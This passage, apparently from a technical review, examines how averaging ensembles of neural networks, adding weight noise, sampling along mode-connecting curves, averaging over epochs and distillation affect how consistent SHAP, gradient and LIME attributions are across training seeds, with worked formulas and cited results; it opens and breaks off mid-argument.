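F(x) = (1/M) Σₘ fₘ(x)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the input gradient of F is the average of the instances' gradients. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path and multiplies the total by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the same for every instance, so the integrated gradients of F are also the average of the instances' integrated gradients. The expected output of F when only the features in S are known is the average of the instances' expected outputs. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of such expectations, and the weights depend only on feature counts, so the exact SHAP values of F are the average of the instances' exact SHAP values. This also holds for sampled SHAP values if all instances use the same samples.

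For these three methods, the averaged attribution is the exact attribution of a deployable model. In the dataset with two identical inputs, instance A has the weights (1.5, 0.5) and instance B has (0.5, 1.5). Their average is F = x₁ + x₂, whose gradient is (1, 1). With more instances, the difference between F's two weights approaches zero, because it is the average of the random starting differences. A bank that scores applicants with F can give them the averaged attribution as a faithful explanation, but it has to run all M networks for each applicant.

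Averaging the networks' attributions only works if the ensemble averages the same quantity that the attributions explain. Suppose a bank averages the networks' probabilities but explains their logits. For two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its logit. This factor is 0.24 for a network with p = 0.6 and 0.0099 for one with p = 0.99, so the first network's logit gradient counts about 24 times as much in the gradient of the averaged probability. A plain average of the logit gradients would weight them equally and so describe a different model.

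Several common procedures break the equality altogether:

- **Majority votes.** A vote outputs a label, which is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Black and colleagues let their ensembles vote but average the members' gradients towards the winning class. The result describes an averaged score, and the score and the vote can conflict. If three networks give approval probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, the vote approves the applicant, while the average of 0.40 does not.
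- **Absolute values.** Caraker and colleagues average absolute SHAP values, first over the test examples and then over the models, in a method they call DASH. Suppose a feature raises the predicted risk by 0.3 in half of the instances and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half. The average absolute value is 0.3, yet the feature has no effect in the averaged model. The 0.3 measures how strongly a typical instance uses the feature.
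- **GradCAM.** The standard version sets negative values to zero. If a cell has the value 0.4 in one instance and −0.4 in another, averaging the finished maps gives 0.2, while averaging before this step gives 0.
- **LIME with feature selection.** LIME's linear fit averages exactly if all instances use the same altered inputs, but many users keep only the strongest few features. Suppose two instances have the coefficients (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 0.4) on unrelated features, and LIME keeps one feature for each. The average of the two explanations is (0.25, 0.2), which puts the first feature on top. The averaged model has the coefficients (0.25, 0.4), so LIME would keep only the second.

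These averages still become steadier as M grows, but they no longer explain the averaged model exactly, so users have to treat them as summaries of many models.

### How agreement grows with the number of instances

Suppose each instance's attribution is a signal that all instances share plus noise that is independent from seed to seed. If S is the squared length of the signal and V the total variance of the noise, the agreement of two instances, measured as a correlation or cosine similarity, is about the same ratio as in the previous section:

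r = S/(S + V)

Averaging M instances leaves the signal unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by M. Two separate ensembles of M instances therefore agree to the degree S/(S + V/M), which in terms of r is

Mr/(1 + (M − 1)r)

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions.

For example, Woerl and colleagues measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 for the gradients of 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette. The ratio is √(S/V), so r = 0.59²/(1 + 0.59²) ≈ 0.26. For ensembles of 30 networks, the formula gives 30 × 0.26/(1 + 29 × 0.26) ≈ 0.91. The table also includes the highest ratios that SHAP and LIME reached in the same study.

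| Instances per ensemble | SHAP (ratio 0.42) | Gradient (ratio 0.59) | LIME (ratio 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The first few instances increase agreement most. The number of instances needed for an agreement of 0.9 is 9 divided by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 26 for the gradient and 52 for SHAP at its best. An agreement of 0.99 takes 11 times as many.

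These numbers are slightly optimistic because the average of 30 maps still contains some noise, which inflates the measured signal. Subtracting this noise lowers the gradient's ratio only from 0.59 to about 0.56. The correction has a much greater effect on SHAP's lowest ratio of 0.25, where it raises the number of instances needed for an agreement of 0.9 from 144 to about 300.

The assumption of independent noise is safe when every network has its own seed and the data are fixed. But the shared signal is the average over all seeds, so it includes any mistake that all the networks make. If every network relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the ensemble's attribution will consistently highlight that label. Woerl and colleagues point out that the average also depends on the architecture and the dataset. High agreement between ensembles therefore means only that the seed no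 longer matters much.

### How many instances does it take to rank two features?

Users often care more about which of two features ranks higher than about the agreement of whole attributions. As before, Δ is the gap between the two features' average scores and σ the standard deviation of their difference over seeds. Averaging M instances reduces this spread to σ/√M, so with a normal distribution the probability that an ensemble puts the two features in the wrong order is

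Φ(−Δ√M/σ)

"Wrong" here means different from the order that an average over all possible seeds would give. The probability falls to 5% when Δ√M/σ reaches 1.645. Squaring gives the rule that Caraker and colleagues recommend:

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

If the gap between the two average scores equals the spread, three instances are enough. If the gap is half the spread, 11 are needed, and if it is a quarter of the spread, 44 are needed. If the two averages are equal, no number of instances produces a reliable order.

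Two ensembles disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. If each independently has a 5% chance of error, this happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases, so they agree in 90.5% of cases rather than 95%.

Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating Δ and σ from a pilot run of five models. This works for clear differences but not for close ones, because an estimate of Δ/σ from n models has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, or 0.45 for five models. A pair with a true ratio of 0.15 needs about 120 models, but a pilot run could easily estimate the ratio as 0.6, and the rule would then give only eight.

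The median can replace the mean, and a few failed training runs cannot distort it. Caraker and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores, the median needs about 57% more models than the mean to reach the same precision. Dropping the most extreme 5% of scores at each end before taking the mean gives some of the same protection and needs less than 1% more models. Neither alternative is linear, so neither gives the exact attribution of the averaged model.

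### Testing the rule on boosted trees

Caraker and colleagues tested how quickly averaging stabilises attributions on the breast cancer dataset, using 50 boosted decision tree models. These are not neural networks, but the formulas apply to any kind of model. The models also had different splits between training and test data, so the spread in attributions reflects the split as well as the seed.

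The hardest pair was "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98. Their average absolute SHAP values were 0.940 and 0.901, a gap of about 0.15 times the spread. Under the rule, this pair therefore needs 2.71/0.15² ≈ 120 models. The table compares the measured flip rates with the formula's predicted rate of disagreement between two newly trained ensembles.

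| Models averaged | Measured flip rate | Calculated for new ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 49% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 49% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 47% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 43% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 25% |

The measurements fit the formula fairly well for averages of up to 25 models. Averaging ten models hardly helps with such a close pair, and even with 25, the pair's order flips in almost a third of cases.

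The zero in the last row is a consequence of the experiment's design. Only 50 models existed, so every comparison at that size was between an average and itself. The same problem probably makes the figure for 25 models too low, because two random sets of 25 share half their members on average. According to the formula, two new ensembles of 50 would still disagree about a quarter of the time.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that 50 models recover the true order, with perimeter slightly ahead, but their own significance test doesn't support this. The test multiplies Δ/σ by √M, which gives 0.15 × √50 ≈ 1.06, well below the 1.96 they require before calling an order reliable. The figure of 120 models is just as uncertain. With a standard error of 0.14, the true Δ/σ could be zero, or it could be as high as 0.43, in which case 15 models would be enough.

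The evidence is better for less extreme pairs. Among the breast cancer pairs for which the rule requires 25 models or fewer, averages over 25 models flipped at most 3% of the time. Caraker and colleagues also compared the formula's predictions with the flip rates of single models for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. The predicted and observed rates were close when the gap was at least half the spread. For smaller gaps, the formula predicted an average rate of 40%, but the observed rate was 18%, so the rule may require more models than some close pairs need.

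A test on artificial data shows that averaging helps because it includes retrained models. For pairs of correlated features, the flip rate was 16% to 19% for single models and 3% to 4% for averages of 25 models. Averaging SHAP values recomputed for one model on resampled data left the rate at 16% to 19%, because the result still depends on that model's seed.

Averaging 25 models does not always bring the flip rate below 1%, although Caraker and colleagues state that it does and recommend using at least that many. In their own results on Taiwanese credit card customers, averages of 25 had a mean flip rate of 4% for correlated pairs, and the bills for two neighbouring months flipped 16% of the time. In a simulated lending test, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models a lender used, while the averaged explanation gave everyone a stable reason. But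 25 models make only one average of 25, so this stability may again come from comparing an average with itself.

### Seven datasets with neural networks

Black and colleagues ran the broadest test on neural networks and avoided the problem of a small pool. They trained 500 networks from different seeds for each of five tabular datasets, and 200 for each of two image datasets. They then randomly assembled ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks, 24 of each size for tabular data and 10 for images. Two ensembles of 20 drawn from 500 networks share less than one member on average, so overlap can't explain their agreement. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with networks that differed by one missing training example instead of by seed.

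The table gives the agreement between single networks' gradients for all seven datasets, again with two different inputs as the baseline. The values in the last column are calculated rather than measured. They come from applying the formula for M = 20 to the correlation between single instances.

| Dataset | Top-5 agreement, same input, two seeds | Top-5 agreement, two inputs, one network | Correlation, same input, two seeds | Calculated correlation, ensembles of 20 |
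|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 12% | 14% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | 67% | 37% | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Adult (income) | 83% | 46% | 0.93 | above 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 26% | 0% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Colon (tissue images) | 63% | 0% | 0.92 | above 0.99 |

The Fashion-MNIST results show why one measure is not enough. Two networks' maps of the same image agreed far better on the top five pixels than one network's maps of two different images, but the correlation was 0.61 in both comparisons. On the structural similarity index, the maps of the same image scored 0.25 and the maps of different images scored 0.50, so by that measure changing the seed altered the map more than changing the image did.

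Attributions agreed more closely between ensembles than between single networks, and agreement increased with ensemble size. Black and colleagues report that averaging doubled agreement on the main measures across all datasets combined. The formula predicts a similar gain. For the five tabular datasets, the calculated correlations are on average 1.9 times those of single networks, with large gains on German Credit and Seizure and hardly any on Adult, where the correlation was already high. Black and colleagues describe the increase as linear in the number of members, but the formula predicts a steep rise that gradually levels off. A linear rise could not continue for long because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

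Part of the improvement may come from the choice of output. For an ensemble, Black and colleagues average all gradients towards the class that wins the vote. If each single network's gradient instead refers to the class that network predicts, then in a two-class problem the gradients of two networks with different predictions tend to point in opposite directions. Different ensembles rarely predict different classes, so this conflict mostly disappears. The effect would be greatest on German Credit, where the networks' predictions differed most.

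The ensembles were about as accurate as single networks, so their main drawback is the extra computation. An ensemble of 20 networks needs 20 times as much computation as a single network for training, prediction and explanation.

### Ensembles that decline to answer

On some inputs the members of an ensemble split almost evenly, and another ensemble could easily make the opposite prediction. Black and colleagues therefore propose selective ensembles, which make no prediction when the vote is too close.

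Each member votes for a label. The method counts the votes for the two most popular labels and computes the probability of a split at least this lopsided if each of those votes were a fair coin toss. If this probability, the p-value, is at most α, the ensemble returns the winning label. Otherwise it abstains. Black and colleagues mainly use α = 0.05.

An ensemble of five abstains on every input, even when all its members agree. Five coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2/32, so a unanimous vote gives p = 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold. Six members can answer if they are unanimous, since p is then 0.031. An ensemble of 10 needs at least nine votes for the winner, an ensemble of 15 needs 12 and an ensemble of 20 needs 15. The required majority falls from 90% to 75% between 10 and 20 members, and larger ensembles abstain less often.

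| Dataset | Abstention, 10 members | Abstention, 20 members | Accuracy of ordinary vote, 20 members | Accuracy with abstentions counted as errors, 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 29.1% | 16.5% | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.9% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Warfarin | 5.0% | 3.1% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Adult | 4.3% | 2.4% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 3.9% | 2.3% | 82.2% | 81.0% |
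| Colon | 3.2% | 1.9% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Seizure | 2.6% | 1.4% | 97.5% | 96.7% |

The method guarantees that, for any input, a selective ensemble has a probability of at most α of returning a label other than the one most instances would give in the long run. So if ensembles abstain on a share β of inputs, two of them give different results on at most 2(α + β) of inputs, counting an answer and an abstention as different. The bound is loose. For German Credit with 20 members, it is 2 × (0.05 + 0.165) = 43%.

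Two selective ensembles never returned different labels for the same test input on any of the seven datasets. For 57% of the German Credit inputs, at least one pair of single networks disagreed. With ordinary votes among 20 networks, this fell to 15.5%, and the rate on the other datasets was between 1% and 3%. The result for selective ensembles doesn't count cases in which one ensemble answers and another abstains, so an applicant could still get a decision from one ensemble and none from another.

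Abstention rates can also differ between groups. On German Credit, ensembles of 20 abstained for 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones. Black and colleagues advise checking abstention rates by group before using the method for sensitive decisions.

Selective ensembles help much less with attributions than with labels. Abstaining on inputs with close votes made the remaining explanations noticeably more consistent on German Credit, where abstentions were common, but there is no guarantee like the one for labels. The test uses only the votes, so a unanimous ensemble can still contain networks that reject an applicant based on different features.

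### A study that found little benefit

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed were more pessimistic. In *Agree to Disagree*, they report that even advanced ensembles have the same problem of inconsistent explanations as single networks. They tested SHAP and integrated gradients on handwritten digits (MNIST) and chest X-rays.

Their measure of consistency differs from those in the other studies. They collect the attributions of two models for many images and train a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell which model produced each one. If the classifier's accuracy is A, the consistency of the two models is 1 − 2|A − 0.5|. Consistency is 1 if the classifier performs at chance and 0 if it is always right.

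| Data and method | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, SHAP | 0.00 (ResNet18) | 0.22 (10 ResNets) |
| X-rays, SHAP | 0.33 (DenseNet-121) | 0.34 (3 DenseNets) |
| Digits, integrated gradients | 0.00 (small convolutional network) | 0.00 (3 networks) |

None of these ensembles simply averages many independently trained instances. The ensemble of 10 uses a training method designed to make its members differ. One ensemble of three varies its members' settings, and the other trains its members on different subsets of the X-rays and combines them by voting. An ensemble of only three would bring limited benefit even under ideal conditions. If single instances agree at 0.26, the formula gives an agreement of 0.51 for ensembles of three.

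The measure is also very sensitive to tiny systematic differences. Suppose two models produce nearly identical maps of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST image, but each pixel's average score differs between the models by 0.2 standard deviations. The two maps of the same image then have a correlation of about 0.98. A single pixel is almost useless for identifying which model produced a map, but a classifier can combine all 784. If the pixels vary independently, its accuracy is Φ(0.2 × √784/2) = Φ(2.8), or 99.7%, and the consistency is practically zero. Averaging ten instances would shrink the difference per pixel to 0.063 standard deviations but raise the consistency only to about 0.38.

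The consistency score can also be too high. If two models produced the same set of heat maps but assigned each map to a different image, they would disagree on every image. The classifier could still only guess which model a map came from, so the consistency would be 1.

Watson and colleagues show that a classifier can still distinguish small ensembles by their attributions. Their measure does not capture whether two ensembles highlight the same parts of the same image. Their results also give some support to averaging, since only the largest ensemble, with 10 members, clearly improved on a single network.

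## Can an ensemble be built from fewer training runs?

An ensemble of 20 instances requires 20 training runs, which is practical for a small credit model but not for a very large network. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) creates extra members by modifying a few trained instances. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (Gyawali, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reuses the intermediate versions of a network that training produces anyway. Both approaches increase agreement between seeds, but a single run cannot fully replace several independent ones.

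### Adding noise to the weights

Weight perturbation makes many slightly different networks out of each trained instance:

1. Train n instances from different seeds.
2. Make m copies of each instance. In each copy, add random Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to the weights or biases of one layer.
3. Average the outputs of all n × m copies and explain this average.

Making noisy copies of a trained network takes almost no computation, so ten training runs can produce an ensemble of 500 networks. Adding noise to weights is an older idea. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) averaged the explanations of noisy copies in *NoiseGrad* to get better explanations, whereas Ley and colleagues want the explanations from different seeds to agree.

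A single ReLU unit shows how the noise helps. The unit computes z = w·x + b and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is therefore w when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Suppose two instances contain the same unit with slightly different biases b, so that z is 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other. Their gradients are w and 0. Averaging over Gaussian noise in the bias changes the gradient to

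w · Φ(z/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the two gradients become 0.58w and 0.42w. The noise turns a sudden jump into a gradual change, so a small difference between instances no longer has a large effect.

Noise cannot remove every difference between instances, however. In a linear model, noise with mean zero cancels out when the copies are averaged. In the dataset with two identical inputs, noisy copies of instance A therefore average to (1.5, 0.5) and noisy copies of instance B to (0.5, 1.5), however many copies there are. Perturbation smooths the fine detail of a network's function, but a general tendency to rely more on one of two correlated features can remain.

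The benefit of adding noise depends heavily on which layer receives it. On HELOC, a dataset on homeowners' credit risk, Ley and colleagues made 20 copies of each instance, adding noise only to the first layer's biases. Agreement between instances on the top five features, counting only features with the same sign, rose from about 0.62 to 0.74, while accuracy stayed about the same. On three of their five datasets, noise in deeper layers brought no significant improvement.

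The ReLU example suggests why. A network's gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Noise in the first layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so it blurs the switching points throughout the network, while noise in the third layer leaves the jumps from the first two layers in place.

Agreement can keep rising with more noise even as accuracy falls. If σ is very large, Φ(z/σ) is close to 0.5 for every unit and input, so a network with one hidden layer gives all applicants nearly the same gradient. Such uniform explanations can be very stable, but the averaged model loses too much detail to predict well. Ley and colleagues therefore chose the noise level that gave the highest agreement without reducing test accuracy by more than 1%.

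### Sampling networks along a curve

The second method looks for new ensemble members between two trained instances. A straight line between their weights usually passes through inaccurate networks. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained five ResNet20 networks on CIFAR10 and mixed their weights in random proportions. The mixtures were on average about 72 percentage points less accurate than the original networks.

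Curved paths often avoid this problem. Mode connectivity means that two instances can be connected by a path along which the loss stays low. Ley and colleagues use a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²ω₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ω₂, for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the weights of the two instances, and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. Halfway along, the network's weights are ¼ω₁ + ½θ + ¼ω₂. The procedure has three steps:

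1. Place θ on the straight line between ω₁ and ω₂.
2. For each batch of training data, pick a random t, compute the loss of the network φ(t), and adjust θ to reduce it.
3. Sample several values of t and average the outputs of the corresponding networks.

An ensemble built from n instances uses n/2 such curves, each connecting a different pair. To save time, Ley and colleagues trained the endpoints and the bend together from scratch. They estimate that this takes as much computation as training two instances separately. They found that the endpoints finished close to the instances trained from the same seeds.

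The networks along the curve are useful only if they compute different functions from the endpoints. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that predictions change along a low-loss path while accuracy stays fairly constant. In a linear model, averaging over the whole curve gives the weights (ω₁ + θ + ω₂)/3. If θ is at the midpoint, this is just the average of the two endpoints, so the curve adds nothing. Any gain has to come from training moving θ off the midpoint or from the network's nonlinearity.

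### Results on five financial datasets

For each of five datasets, Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks that had three hidden layers and differed only in their starting weights. For each ensemble size up to 20, they drew 50 ensembles that shared no networks and compared all 1,225 pairs, so overlap could not inflate the agreement. They computed attributions with input gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP values for neural networks.

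The stricter top-five measure counts a match only if two ensembles give a person the same top five features with the same signs, in any order. With input gradients on HELOC, single instances almost never matched. Ordinary ensembles needed 12 instances to match in about 40% of comparisons for a typical person. Ensembles that combined both methods, by sampling networks along a curve and adding noise to each, needed only two. On Adult, the number of instances needed to pass 60% fell from 20 to 4.

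The table shows the average match rates for SmoothGrad when every ensemble starts from four trained instances.

| Dataset (number of features) | Single instance | Ordinary ensemble | Noise | Curves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (23) | 6% | 25% | 43% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit (70) | 1% | 9% | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| Adult (6) | 29% | 48% | 54% | 53% | 61% |
| Default Credit (90) | 0% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
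| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 57% | 75% | 76% | 82% | 83% |

The combination did best on every dataset, but exact matches remained rare when there were many features. On Default Credit, two combined ensembles shared 75% of their top five features on average, yet all five matched in only 11% of comparisons. This would probably matter less to a lender that gives applicants one or two main reasons than to one that lists all five.

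Gains were generally smaller for DeepSHAP, where single instances already agreed more on most datasets. The match rate on HELOC rose from 39% for ordinary ensembles to 55% for the combination, but only from 60% to 62% on Give Me Some Credit. On German Credit, curves did worse than ordinary ensembles (22% against 27%), and noise alone did best (32%). The best method therefore depends on the data and the explanation method.

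The training setup may exaggerate the initial instability. Ley and colleagues left out weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, because both could reduce the variation they wanted to study. Their German Credit networks were about 93% accurate on the training data but only 73% on the test data, a sign of heavy overfitting. But they also kept the order of the data fixed, which removes one source of disagreement. Networks trained in the usual way could start from a different level of agreement and gain more or less from these methods.

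Ley and colleagues compared each kind of ensemble only with others of the same kind. Two combined ensembles could agree with each other and still rank features differently from a large ordinary ensemble, because smoothing changes the model. This matters little to a bank that deploys the combined ensemble and explains its outputs, but a scientist who wants the average over all seeds would first have to compare the combined ensemble with a large ordinary one.

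### Averaging over epochs and settings

Gyawali and colleagues take extra ensemble members from the training process. They compute importance scores after each epoch (a pass through the training data) and average them, whereas the usual practice is to use only the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

They first trained networks from five random starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they averaged the absolute attributions over a sample of test images. Averaging these scores over all epochs raised the correlation between the five runs clearly on MNIST but only slightly on CIFAR-10. This held for gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. Scores varied most for weak features and for features highly correlated with others.

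Gyawali and colleagues' full method also averages over hyperparameter settings, such as the number of layers and the strength of a penalty on the weights. Many of the resulting networks are poor, so the team tried two ways to select good ones. The first takes the networks with the lowest loss in cross-validation, which tests networks on data held out from training. The second samples networks by statistical leverage, which is high when a network's importance scores stand out from the rest.

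They tested the method on feature selection with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial feature that has the same correlations as a real one but provides no additional information about the outcome. The procedure selects a real feature only if its importance exceeds that of its knockoff by a margin chosen to keep the expected share of false selections at or below 20%.

Gyawali and colleagues used simulated data in which 25 of 500 features affected the outcome. They trained networks with 300 settings for 300 epochs each, which gave 90,000 versions per dataset, and averaged the scores of 500 of them. At a medium signal strength, the best network by cross-validation found 52.7% of the relevant features, or about 13 of 25. Averaging raised this to 55.9% when they chose the 500 by loss and to 60.0%, or about 15 of 25, when they chose them by leverage.

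The relevant features in the real datasets are unknown, so Gyawali and colleagues counted how many features each method selected at the same target rate of false selections.

| Dataset | Best network | Average of all | Lowest loss | Highest leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in Alzheimer's disease (7,596 features) | 46 | 8 | 60 | 61 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 3 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Diabetes (8 features) | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

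Averaging over all the networks did worse than the single best network on two of the three datasets, probably because many of them were badly trained. Selecting good networks first avoided this. The counts suggest greater power to detect relevant features, but they don't show whether another set of seeds would identify the same features.

### Are the epochs of one run independent enough?

Averaging over epochs cannot remove a preference that lasts for the whole run. In the dataset with two identical inputs, training never changes the difference between the two weights. Instance A starts at (0.8, −0.2) and ends at (1.5, 0.5), so its average is (1.15, 0.15). Instance B's average is (0.15, 1.15). The cosine similarity of the two final attributions is 0.6, but that of the averages is only 0.26, because the early epochs contain the same difference between the seeds but little signal.

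More generally, let V be the variance of an attribution over seeds, and let B be the part of V due to differences between runs that persist throughout training. Averaging over epochs within one run can reduce the variance to B at best, whereas averaging M independent runs reduces it to V/M. Averaging over epochs therefore reduces the variance no more than averaging V/B independent runs would, however many epochs are used. If B is half of V, the limit is equivalent to two runs.

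Neighbouring epochs also tend to have similar attributions. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove a bound for integrated gradients. If a network's gradient changes by at most K times the change in its weights, the attributions of two versions with weights u and v differ by at most

K · ‖x − x′‖ · ‖u − v‖

where x′ is the baseline. Late in training the weights often move very little, so each further epoch adds little new information. ReLU networks don't strictly meet the condition, because their gradients can jump.

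Experiments on predictions also suggest that the individual run has a strong effect. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data. The spread of the networks' predictions around their average was 0.384 for independent runs but only 0.153 for different points in one run. If attributions behaved the same way, B would be about 60% of V, and using all the epochs of one run would help less than using two independent runs.

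Leaving more training time between the saved versions does not fully solve the problem. Lion and colleagues continued one run for five times the usual length, saved five networks along the way and averaged their predictions. On CIFAR10 this nearly matched averaging five independent runs (94.0% against 94.4% accuracy). On CIFAR100, single networks reached 73.4%, while averaging gave 75.0% for the saved networks and 78.2% for the independent runs. Starting five runs from one partly trained network gave 75.9%. Gyawali and colleagues' epochs are much closer together than these saved networks, so they probably offer less variety.

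Snapshot ensembles are meant to produce varied networks by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate and saving a network in each cycle. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), these networks typically stay in the same low-loss region. The review describes sampling networks around several independent runs as a more successful compromise that recovers much of the benefit of an ordinary ensemble. This resembles Ley and colleagues' approach of adding noise to several instances rather than one.

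Other ensembles that need fewer training runs have a similar weakness. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix, which is multiplied by a small set of numbers specific to each member. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, ten members need about 272,000 parameters instead of 2.6 million. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found that BatchEnsemble's members made almost the same predictions on CIFAR-10. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weights were also nearly identical, so their gradients would probably be similar. Zamyatin and colleagues note that larger networks with longer training have given better results.

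Dropout can also produce many networks from one if it stays active after training. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) uses these networks to estimate how much equally good models can disagree, and reports that this is up to 20 to 5,000 times faster than methods such as retraining. In a linear model, averaging many of these networks multiplies the original weights by a constant, so the relative weights of the features still depend on the seed.

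The studies of saved networks, BatchEnsemble and dropout measured predictions rather than attributions. They suggest that independent runs are hard to replace, but networks with similar predictions can still have different gradients. Only a comparison of attributions across seeds could show how many training runs each method avoids.

### Training, storage and inference costs

The methods need less training but can need more computation for each explanation. In the table, n is the number of trained instances, m the number of noisy copies and s the number of points sampled on each curve.

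| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights to store | Networks to evaluate per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | n | n | n |
| Noise | n | n | n × m |
| Curves | about n | 1.5n | n × s/2 |
| Noise and curves | about n | 1.5n | n × s × m/2 |
| Averaging over E epochs | 1 | E | E |

Noise takes little storage because a program can recreate it from a stored random seed. If the program instead drew new noise for every request, the same applicant's explanation would vary slightly. Averaging over epochs requires no stored networks if the researcher computes all the scores during training, as for a fixed dataset. But a lender that has to explain future decisions would need to keep a network from every epoch. Averaging over hyperparameter settings requires a separate training run for each setting, so it adds little compute only for a team that would train those networks anyway.

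On HELOC, one training run processes 7,896 examples 20 times, or about 158,000 examples in total. Training two instances instead of 12 therefore avoids processing about 1.6 million examples. But with 100 noisy copies, as in Ley and colleagues' experiments, and an assumed ten points on the curve, each explanation needs 1,000 gradient computations instead of 12. A gradient computation takes about as much work as processing one training example, so the extra work cancels the saving after about 1,600 explanations. The combined method therefore suits a study that explains a few hundred cases, while a lender that explains many thousands of decisions would use less computation with 12 ordinary instances.

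## Can a single network give the explanations of an ensemble?

An ensemble of even 12 ordinary instances requires storing 12 networks and running all of them for every explanation. To replace the ensemble with a single network, researchers have tried training a new network to imitate it, averaging the instances' weights, and keeping the instance with the cleanest attributions. Imitation has the best evidence, but all three approaches can leave the attributions partly dependent on the seed.

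### Distilling an ensemble

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which can be another model or an ensemble. *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation* (Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEGU, a version for networks that predict how strongly a stretch of DNA regulates genes. An attribution for such a network scores every letter of the sequence. Biologists use the scores to find motifs, the short patterns that regulatory proteins bind to.

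DEGU has three steps:

1. Train 10 networks with the same architecture from different seeds.
2. Run all 10 on every training sequence, and record the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of their predictions.
3. Train a student with two outputs, μ̂ for the mean and σ̂ for the standard deviation.

The student's loss for one sequence is

(μ̂ − μ)² + λ(σ̂ − σ)²

with λ = 1. The measured activity does not appear in it, so the student learns only from the ensemble's predictions. The second output preserves information that a student of the mean alone would lose, namely how much the 10 networks disagreed. If a laboratory has measured each sequence at least three times, DEGU can add a third output for the spread of the measurements. The second output describes disagreement about predictions, however, and Brunet and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to which explanations are unstable.

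Zhou and colleagues tested DEGU on the activity of fly DNA sequences, the activity of human sequences in two cell lines, and profiles of DNA accessibility along human chromosomes. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, apart from the extra outputs. On the activity data, they predicted more accurately than ordinarily trained networks and often came close to the ensemble. Distillation with a quarter of the fly data gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training on all of it. But on the accessibility profiles, the students were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

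### How consistent were the students' attributions?

To compare attributions, Zhou and colleagues trained 10 students from different seeds and took the 1,000 test sequences with the highest activity. They computed input gradients and DeepSHAP scores for the 10 students and for the 10 ordinary networks that had served as teachers. They then measured two things:

- **Distance from the ensemble.** This is the root-mean-square difference between one network's attribution map and the average map of the 10 teachers.
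- **Spread over seeds.** They computed the variance of each score over 10 networks, added up the variances across the whole sequence and took the square root.

The students did better on both measures in all the prediction tasks, and known motifs stood out more clearly in an example map. Smaller scores alone could have explained the students' smaller spread, so the researchers divided each map by its largest score and compared the networks again. The students were still more consistent. The main text shows these gains in plots and significance tests but gives no number for their size.

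The first comparison was slightly biased against the students, because each ordinary network had contributed a tenth of the average map and so pulled the average towards itself. If V is the variance of an attribution over seeds, the expected squared distance to the average is 0.9V for a member of the ensemble and 1.1V for an unrelated network. The students were still closer to the average.

The second comparison has a problem that works in the students' favour. All 10 students learned from the same 10 teachers, so any quirk in that ensemble's average counts as agreement. Suppose the signal common to all seeds has the squared length S, and each student adds noise of its own with variance W. The average of 10 teachers contains noise of V/10. Two students of one ensemble then agree to the degree

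(S + V/10)/(S + V/10 + W)

while two students of separately trained ensembles agree only to the degree

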